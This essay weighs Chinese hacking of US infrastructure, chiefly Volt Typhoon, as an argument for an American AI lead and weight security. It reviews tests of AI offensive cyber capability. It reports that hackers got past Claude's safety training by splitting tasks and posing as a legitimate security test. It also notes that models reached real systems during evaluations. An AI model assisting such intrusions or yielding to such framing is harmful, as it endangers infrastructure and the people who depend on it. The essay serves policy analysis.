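# The Chinese cyber threat as an argument for racing China and protecting AI model weights

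## Chinese access to US infrastructure and the terms of the debate

Volt Typhoon is the US and allied name for a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into the networks of American water, energy, transport and communications companies and kept its access, in some cases for five years or more. US agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis or war, most probably over Taiwan. Gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in peacetime in order to disrupt it later is called prepositioning.

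People who argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence often cite the group, so its actions and the evidence for its motives matter well beyond network security.

### Prepositioning, espionage, theft and sabotage

The best-known recent case of network espionage is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation whose hackers got deep into the systems of American telephone companies. After the federal government announced the breach in October 2024, officials advised prominent people to use encrypted messaging or assume that Beijing could read their messages. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a May 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the hackers sifted the data finely enough to pick out individuals, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then candidates. The commentary adds that the United States still cannot say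 with confidence that the hackers have gone.

Theft of trade secrets uses much the same methods for commercial gain. Ciaran Martin, in *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, describes it as the main business of Chinese hackers until about 2013. Loosely supervised groups took research and designs from Western companies, noisily and with few consequences, until a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reduced their activity for some years. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) quotes a 2018 estimate that such theft amounted to more than $400 billion a year. The estimate came from Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence service. Copying an American company's AI model would be theft of this kind, and a group's skill at hiding inside a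 water utility is only indirect evidence of whether it could steal a model.

Sabotage means actually causing damage, such as stopping a pump or shutting down a pipeline. China had no history of sabotage when Martin wrote, and he attributed what serious disruption of Western infrastructure there had been in the 2020s to criminals based in Russia.

Prepositioning falls between spying and sabotage. The intruder gets in as a spy would but takes little and breaks nothing, because the value of the access lies in what somebody could do with it later. Martin describes that later use as dozens or hundreds of simultaneous ransomware attacks, but with no option of restoring services by paying a ransom. A saboteur in waiting and a patient spy can look alike to an investigator for years.

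### Volt Typhoon's record, 2021 to 2026

Microsoft (2023) dated the group's activity from mid-2021 and reported break-ins in Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The victims included organizations in utilities, shipping, construction and education. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, and thought they also meant to spy. It published the warning on 24 May 2023 alongside a joint advisory from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

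The hackers got in through an internet-facing security device, took account details from it and then signed in as an employee would. They rarely installed malicious software. Instead, they typed commands into the administrative tools built into Windows, a practice called "living off the land", and sent their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers so that it blended in with ordinary connections. Antivirus programs therefore have little to find, and defenders have to notice that a genuine account is behaving oddly.

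The US government targeted the routers first. In a court-approved operation in December 2023, the FBI deleted the group's malware from hundreds of them. The Justice Department announced the operation the following month in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The routers were part of the KV Botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one controller. Nearly all the routers were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. The FBI also blocked reinfection, but restarting a router removed that protection.

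In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI issued the fullest official account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. Their staff had by then responded to incidents inside victims' networks, and they confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They also found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which puts the start of its activity around 2019, earlier than Microsoft had thought. The agencies stated high confidence about the group's purpose, compared with Microsoft's moderate confidence.

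The next relevant large federal operation against Chinese hackers of infrastructure came on 26 August 2026 and targeted a group other than Volt Typhoon. The Justice Department (2026) seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QTFY, a group working for a company in Nanjing, had built and run both. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected them, and QTRouter hid the origin of attacks behind those devices, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ*. The main users were China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, and QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries.

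Officials presented the seizure as a defence of critical infrastructure, and the victims included power companies and hospitals, but the organisations that officials named first were NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several government departments. An FBI official said that the company sold stolen data. This looks mostly like espionage for hire. The case also gives a glimpse of how hacking groups are supplied. *The infrastructure quartermaster*, by the American telecommunications company Lumen, describes a private contractor, possibly in Nanjing, that rented a means of concealment to several Chinese hacking groups at once. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, can watch traffic on the internet's main lines.

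On 28 October 2026 the same team published Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), which contains the most important new findings about Volt Typhoon itself. It describes a covert system that the group had started using by November 2023, shortly before the FBI cleaned the routers in its old botnet, and used more heavily afterwards. The hackers link several hijacked devices into a chain, reach one target through it, wipe their traces and discard the chain. They can build a new one in under two minutes. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that sessions last about four hours on average and that the chains have drawn on more than 27 classes of device. Horka said that "there isn't one network to take down", unlike the old botnet, which the FBI could dismantle.

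Over three years, Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims. The investigations that followed uncovered four confirmed zero-days and one likely one (software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix). Most of these flaws were in products that let one administrator control many machines, so a single break-in could give attackers access to a whole company or its customers. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports, citing sources, that Energy Department facilities and utilities were among those affected.

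"Hundreds of victims" includes universities, IT firms and defence contractors as well as waterworks and railways, and a notification does not mean that anyone gained access to the machinery. Lumen also sells security services. However, Horka warned that his team had not observed all of the group's activity, so the true total may well be higher.

### How officials inferred the purpose

In 2024 the agencies based their public case on the intruders' behaviour and cited no intercepted order or plan. The strength of their judgement depends on how much better that behaviour fits sabotage than any other purpose.

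Some of the hackers' victims were small organisations with weak defences that served larger organisations or important places. A small utility holds little information that a spy would want. Once the hackers had working passwords, they did very little, and the agencies and private investigators saw them take almost nothing except more passwords. They returned to the same organisations over several years to keep those passwords current. They probably copied one victim's central database of user accounts from three servers over four years, and they copied another victim's twice in nine months.

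The third strand of evidence was the hackers' interest in operational technology, the systems that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Engineers distinguish these from information technology, the office computers that handle email and accounts. The agencies saw the group test manufacturers' default passwords on operational systems. In one confirmed case the hackers got into a control system and could have moved to a second. This is the most direct evidence for interpreting the intrusions as preparation for sabotage, but there is little of it. Most of the access the agencies described was to office networks, and an attacker would still have to get from those into the operational systems.

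In American intelligence usage, "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not certainty. The allied agencies added their own qualifications. The Canadians thought the direct threat to their infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, though a failure of American infrastructure would likely hurt Canada too.

The 2026 findings partly support this inference. Black Lotus Labs found the targets concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, where the United States has forces, satellite links and supply networks that it would need in a Pacific war. That fits preparation for a fight over Taiwan. But the same researchers saw the hackers steal documents about military operations, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier observation that they left data alone. Horka told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that he sees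 both prepositioning and espionage. In April 2026, CISA and its foreign partners also warned that Volt Typhoon and others were using hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

The purpose of the access probably differs by victim. For water systems and railways, prepositioning explains the pattern much better than spying does. Ordinary espionage would explain much of the access to defence contractors, satellite operators and universities with military research, though that access could serve both purposes. Zetter also complains that for years officials described the group in superlatives and gave the public little evidence for them, which is hard to dismiss. The October report supplied some of that evidence, more on the group's skill than on its intent.

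When Martin wrote in 2025, China had not used any of this access to disrupt anything, and by his account the US government saw no sign that it intended to. These preparations show what China wants to be able to do in a war, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would choose to do it.

### Beijing's answers and American operations

China has rejected hacking accusations since 2013, but the Volt Typhoon attribution changed how it does so, according to *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*, a study by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. Chinese bodies began to publish their own reports about the group, and the foundation classes these reports as disinformation. The reports call the affair a farce created by Washington and accuse American agencies of planting false clues that point to other countries. They also object that Microsoft and the Five Eyes listed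 the hackers' techniques without showing how they had tied the hackers to the Chinese state. This last objection has some merit, since Microsoft's May 2023 warning described the methods in great detail but gave almost no detail about the attribution.

The agreement of five governments, the work of private investigators and a meeting in Geneva are all evidence against China's denials. Chinese officials secretly met a delegation from the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the Chinese side had linked years of intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. This startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

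Newspapers overstated the remarks a little by calling them an admission. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's caveat that they were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit acknowledgement. The account comes from unnamed sources on one side. If the Americans understood the remarks correctly, they support the attribution and suggest that Beijing sees some use in Washington knowing about the access, as a warning over Taiwan.

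The United States also conducts cyber operations against China. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that revealed the scale of American surveillance. Martin thinks Western readers underrate how much the leaks shaped Chinese policy. In his account, they stunned Beijing and led to its push for technological self-reliance. He assumes American agencies spy extensively on China today, so he finds talk of retaliation for Salt Typhoon absurd. Beijing also accuses Washington of prepositioning.

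Analysts disagree about who is ahead. Martin called the United States the most capable cyber power "by some distance". A year later the CSIS commentary called China a peer and quoted Dutch military intelligence, which had judged the two countries equal in offensive operations.

### The terms of the argument about AI

Nothing in the Volt Typhoon record depends on AI. Microsoft described people at keyboards, adjusting commands and trying them again, and several of the proposed remedies don't involve AI either. Martin wants better detection, newer equipment and services that can survive the loss of a network. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, argues that getting the hackers out should start with talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. An advocate who uses the intrusions to argue for an AI policy needs further premises, for instance that AI will make such operations more dangerous. The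 argument also relies on a small set of terms.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. RAND, an American research organisation, grades a developer's protection of its weights on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5, according to how strong an attacker the protection can withstand. SL5 protection can withstand the best operations of the most capable states. A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

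Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Export controls are government limits on selling such chips, the machines that make them, or other technology abroad. American officials use "lead" to mean how far ahead in time the best American models are of the best Chinese ones.

The remaining terms describe dangers that do not depend on which country is ahead. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to give up caution for speed because each fears the other will be first.

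Advocates argue that the Chinese threat means the United States must keep its lead in AI and protect the weights of its frontier models from theft, and that it should restrict chip exports to China. Critics argue that if governments treat AI risk as a contest between great powers, each side will cut more corners to win, and too little attention will go to misalignment and loss of control, which would endanger both countries.

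## Whether AI makes hidden access to infrastructure more dangerous

Every version of the argument for racing China assumes that better AI would make Chinese prepositioning worse. "Worse" could mean that hackers get into more networks, stay in them longer, or do more damage when they use their access. Such an operation has four stages: finding a way in, moving through the network, staying hidden and causing physical effects. Researchers have tested AI thoroughly at some of these stages and hardly at all at others.

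Volt Typhoon is the baseline for judging what AI adds, and nobody has shown publicly that it needed AI. Joseph Lin, who runs the company Twenty Technologies, says in his *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that such groups rely less on rare tools than on skill at turning ordinary weaknesses in routers and ageing administrative systems into lasting access at scale. He also cites a 2024 FBI estimate that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber agents and analysts by at least fifty to one, even if all of those staff worked only on China. AI labour helps most where people are in short supply, and by that estimate China has plenty of hackers. But experts who can work undetected inside a control system are presumably much scarcer than hackers in general, so AI might help even a well-staffed state there.

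### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign, which Anthropic had noticed in mid-September. By Anthropic's account, the hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude scouted the networks, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. To get around the model's safety training, the hackers split the job into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude it was helping a security firm with a legitimate test.

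Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, discussed the case at the same hearing as Lin, held on 30 April 2026 by a commission that advises Congress on China. Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) describes how the attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them on real victims. Lohn found the attacks unsophisticated. The tools were old and familiar, and the AI helped because it could try many approaches.

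Lohn thinks this persistence matters more than it might seem to. Defenders put up many barriers, knowing that any one of them may fail, and count on an intruder being stopped by at least one. An AI system that keeps probing and learns where the holes are could defeat that strategy without any brilliant new technique.

The campaign is modest evidence for this. Most attempts failed, and Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret it had found, so the operators had to check its work. The figures all come from Anthropic. The campaign's aim was espionage, and the kinds of target Anthropic listed did not include water or power companies.

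The hackers behind the campaign misused an American product through ordinary customer access. They had not stolen the model's weights, and they were not using a superior Chinese model. If anything, their choice suggests that in 2025 an American model served them better than a Chinese one, even though Anthropic could watch them and close their accounts. Hackers who run a model on their own machines avoid that risk, whether they stole the model or downloaded it legally.

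### Finding a way in

The evidence that AI helps is strongest at this stage. Lohn gives the example of XBow, a company whose AI system found more security flaws than any human competitor on a 2025 leaderboard for "bug bounties", the rewards that firms pay outsiders for reporting such flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Lohn told the commission that the AI companies had a backlog of thousands of new vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic had not released its full list because the volume had overwhelmed it too.

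Later models have gone further. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite".

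For infrastructure, the more relevant finding may be that AI has uncovered flaws in the software built into cheap connected devices. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports these flaws and treats them as a sign of how weak critical infrastructure still is. Volt Typhoon relies on such devices both to get into networks and to hide, so an inexpensive way to find flaws in them would help it.

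It is less clear whether Volt Typhoon needs a previously unknown weakness, since it has managed for years mostly with known ones. AI is more likely to increase the number of weaknesses that attackers can try at once. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), by the journalist Alexander Martin, reports a November 2026 warning from Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale. On this view, AI threatens small utilities more than well-run companies, since a small utility's main protection may have been that attackers had no time for it. Volt Typhoon's choice of victims shows that this protection was always weak, but thousands of utilities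 still rely on it.

### Moving through a network

Once inside a network, an intruder has to find out what is on it, gain more powerful accounts and move from one machine to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can do this without human help, using simulated networks called "cyber ranges".

One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The company's network is small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately left a route for the model to find. AISI reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete it, also without facing active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude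 Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

AISI had underestimated how fast AI cyber capability was growing. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

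So AISI built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. This time AISI did not plant an attack path. According to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit one anyway, in a network whose builders had considered likely threats and had experts check the design.

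AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost about $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its ranges. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

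AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. A Chinese group with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards, as the hackers did with Claude in 2025, and past whatever monitoring OpenAI has in place.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords but began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. This weakens the test as evidence about breaking in from outside. The error matters much less for prepositioning, because Volt Typhoon already has footholds and the question is how far it could get from them.

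The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people watching for intruders or responding to them. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. That's plausible for technical skill, though a good security team might still have cut off their access within the first hour.

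Real networks are often easier to break into than Zero Energy. Alexander Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

### Staying hidden

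Prepositioning depends most on staying undetected and keeping access, and the public evidence about AI is thinnest at this stage. AISI noted in its mid-2026 comparison of open and closed models that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy improved on those ranges, but it still could not show whether a model would go undetected or keep its access for long.

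Irregular tests evasion as one of three subjects in a set of 22 short challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Counting a single success is a reasonable way to score an attempt to break in, because a hacker who can try again needs to succeed only once. But someone who wants to stay in a water company's network for five years must almost never fail, because a single noticed mistake can end their access and warn other victims. No published test comes close to measuring that level of reliability.

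The strengths AI has shown may even make it harder to stay hidden. The 2025 hackers got their results by trying many things, and failed attempts leave traces. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, tried very little once it was inside. That takes restraint more than ingenuity, and a cautious commander might not trust an AI agent with access that took years to build.

AI could still help in less visible ways. A model that can read a network's records could learn how its administrators normally behave and avoid standing out. It could also maintain access to far more victims than a human team could track, including small ones that may have nobody watching for intruders. Both are reasonable guesses about what a competent intelligence service would try, but Black Lotus Labs' account of Volt Typhoon's new concealment network, the most detailed to date, gives no sign that the group depends on AI for either.

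### Causing physical effects

American intelligence agencies already expect Chinese hackers to be able to do some damage. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Lin quotes, they say that US intervention in a war over Taiwan would probably bring "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport. AI would increase the danger only if it made these disruptions more widespread or harder to recover from.

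An attacker who reaches the operational systems still has to understand the machinery those systems control. Lin thinks this is why groups such as Volt Typhoon stay so long. They want to learn how a network fits together, what depends on it and how its owners would restore service.

AI was weak at attacking industrial control systems at the start of 2026 but improved quickly. AISI tests this ability with Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on a control system. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed, but they got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't measure how well they could attack the industrial part. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

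Then in October the American consultancy Booz Allen published results from tests of AI agents in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control systems in just over 16 minutes. They had not seen the systems before, but they worked around obstacles and moved physical equipment. Causing an outage that lasts for days would be much harder than making a machine move, and the laboratory had no operators to notice a valve in the wrong position and close it by hand. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

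Even so, the finding is more directly relevant to prepositioning than the better-known tests of company networks. Attackers who struck many utilities at once would face a different mix of old equipment at each one. They would need either people who had studied every site or a way to learn each site quickly during the attack. Agents that can find their way around an unfamiliar control system in minutes might provide the second. Nobody has shown that such agents would work outside the laboratory, but if they did, the access China already has would become more dangerous even without new break-ins.

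### Lohn's verdict and the evidence since

Lohn told the commission that AI could substantially increase China's ability to break into networks and the number of targets it could pursue, but that the risk was so far "more hypothetical than realized". He said this knowing about the 2025 campaign and Mythos Preview. He thought the real-world evidence showed that attackers were mostly experimenting, while defenders were starting to be overwhelmed by reports of new flaws. It was not yet clear to him which side would benefit more.

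In April the best model could sometimes get through a small, weakly defended network along a route that its testers had planted. By December two models could reliably get through a hardened network with no planted route, and agents had operated industrial equipment in a laboratory. It's no longer reasonable to call the ability hypothetical, at least against targets that nobody is actively defending, which probably include many small utilities.

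There is much less sign of harm. In June the Five Eyes warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Alexander Martin reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the warning, but that attacks had not risen comparably. In November experts still had not seen such a rise. The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result, but attacks have so far lagged behind these forecasts.

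British officials expect this to change soon. Horne spoke of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's more exact judgement that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but will very probably make them faster and more efficient. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called the advance a major step change. These forecasts come from an agency whose job is to get organisations to improve their defences, and they describe attackers in general, not China in particular.

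But the lack of a visible rise in attacks is only weak reassurance about prepositioning, because attack counts miss intruders who have gained access but are waiting to use it. The public record at the end of 2026 could look as it does now whether or not Chinese hackers had started using AI to get into more utilities that summer. Investigators could settle the question by finding traces of AI agents inside a utility, but none has publicly reported doing so. Lohn's conclusion therefore still holds for realized harm, though there is more doubt than in April about how much of that harm anyone would see.

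Chinese hackers would also need access to a suitable model. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. AISI's mid-2026 summaries similarly report that two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and its American counterpart also found in a joint assessment that a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American ones. If a gap of about half a year persisted, Chinese hackers would have their own equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027, and no American company could watch how they used it. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability, and the gap could well be longer this time.

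## The argument that the United States must lead in AI

If Chinese hackers may be only months away from models as good as the best American ones, one response is to make the gap longer. Analysts who favour this often give Volt Typhoon as a reason. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China has hidden access to American infrastructure and would use it in a crisis or war.
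2. AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable.
3. The side with the better AI gains the advantage.
4. The United States can hold a lead in AI for long enough to repair its networks.
5. Therefore the United States should seek the largest lead it can.

Advocates rarely spell out every step of this argument. There is strong evidence that China has access, but weaker evidence that it would use that access. Tests leave little doubt that AI helps attackers. Most of the dispute is about whether better AI brings an advantage and whether Americans would use a lead to fix anything.

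### McGuire, Anthropic and CNAS

The most direct case came in April 2026 from Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) who used to work on technology at the National Security Council. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, and in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, McGuire called such models the most capable cyberweapons ever built. A defender who has the better model first can find and patch flaws before an enemy exploits them. McGuire put China's best models about seven months behind, perhaps slightly more, which gave Americans about that long to harden all their digital infrastructure.

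McGuire thinks the United States could extend its lead to 18 months or more, mainly by tightening export controls but also by cutting off Chinese access to American models. Each extra month would let defenders secure another bank, hospital or power grid. He adds that every new model will require another round of repairs. He doesn't rule out cooperation with Beijing on safety. He points out that during the Cold War the United States kept its technology away from the Soviet nuclear programme but eventually shared devices that prevent unauthorised launches.

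Anthropic published its own version of the argument, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. It describes two imagined futures. In one, American policymakers have closed the gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Defenders use the American models to remove weak points, and Chinese hackers find it harder to gain and keep access to systems. In the other, policymakers have done too little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese military's hackers have got into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

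McGuire wants a lead mostly to gain time for repairs. Anthropic wants one for more reasons, including the power to set international rules for AI, leverage over Beijing and deterrence of aggression. It also argues that a comfortable lead makes AI development safer. Unlike McGuire, Anthropic concedes that China could make up for having slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster than the United States does.

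In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the United States has both a long lead and well-defended networks, and in the bad one it has neither. Anthropic doesn't describe a future in which American models are two years ahead but thousands of water utilities still run old equipment with weak passwords. That future is at least as easy to imagine as the other two, and including it would separate the benefit of the lead from the benefit of fixing the networks.

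Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to its models and competes with Chinese developers. Lohn told the congressional commission that those developers' cheaper models undercut the market for American AI services. Anthropic asks the government to limit these competitors' access to chips, make clear that distilling American models without permission is illegal, and promote American AI abroad. Its commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and McGuire, writing from a think tank, asks for much the same. But much of the evidence on how well Mythos Preview has served defenders also comes from Anthropic, so outside checks on that evidence are important.

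The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from how the United States could lose its lead. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that Chinese models that can replicate the cyber abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 will make intrusions by groups such as Volt Typhoon "faster, harder to detect, and easier to scale". Anthropic made a similar point in a letter to lawmakers, reported by Lawfare. The company accused operators linked to Alibaba of a large distillation campaign and said such campaigns would give Chinese firms "Mythos Preview-level" cyber skills sooner.

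The tests of AI agents reasonably support what CNAS says about speed and scale, but they provide almost no support for what it says about detection. CNAS writes "will", but "could" would fit the evidence better.

### Whether the better model wins

McGuire's reasoning depends on a lead giving defenders time to fix flaws before Chinese models can find them, though he leaves this mostly implicit. This would work if a new American model could find nearly every flaw that a Chinese model of equal ability would find later, and if defenders fixed those flaws in the meantime. The lead could then protect a network even if no American AI was monitoring it on the day of the attack.

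But this works only where somebody fixes the vulnerabilities. An attacker only needs AI or people good enough to beat the particular target's defences, even if the best American company has better AI. A rural water utility, for example, doesn't defend itself with a frontier model.

Attacks in the summer of 2026 illustrate the problem. According to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026), at least 12 states reported attacks in July on the industrial controllers of water and wastewater utilities. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of some systems, and water pressure fell. The suspects were hackers linked to Iran. In August, CISA warned that hackers were using an AI-written script against such controllers.

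According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. The American lead over Iran must therefore be far longer than any lead McGuire hopes to gain over China, yet it did not protect those utilities. A lead might matter more against China because it is a more capable opponent than Iran, but the attacks are strong evidence that a national lead in AI doesn't protect small utilities by itself.

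Unlike McGuire, Segal, who directs CFR's programme on digital policy, expects the advantage to go to whichever country applies AI to defence faster, as he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. Yang and Zhang make the point more bluntly in a commentary on Mythos, writing that Americans "should not confuse being first with being safe". The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes the reverse of McGuire's window, a period in which attackers benefit because defenders are slow to adopt AI. Volt Typhoon has often targeted small organisations, whereas the paper expects the largest to gain most from automated defence because they have the most data to train it on.

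Efforts to protect a lead in AI can conflict with using it. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist, describes such a case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. After Mythos appeared, the White House wanted American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as they could before adversaries had similar tools. In June 2026 it abruptly changed course after reportedly learning that unauthorised people had used restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones. The government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, and access did not return until July.

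Ferren thinks AI can give defenders the advantage, but only if as many of them as possible have it, even if some attackers get it too. He still wants tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, so he isn't against a US lead. He objects to guarding the best models so closely that they are also kept from people who could use them to repair networks.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

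When an AI model reports a possible software flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. They then report it to the software's maintainers (the company or volunteers responsible for the code), who write, test and publish a patch. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. AI has greatly reduced the work of finding flaws, but people still do much of the rest.

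In the software industry, whoever finds a flaw normally waits 90 days before making it public, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

Installation is harder to speed up, and Lohn considers it the hard part because AI can already help write patches. Operators can't easily shut down or restart some systems, and patches occasionally crash the computers they are installed on. A treatment plant manager may therefore be sensible to wait a few months to see whether a patch causes problems elsewhere.

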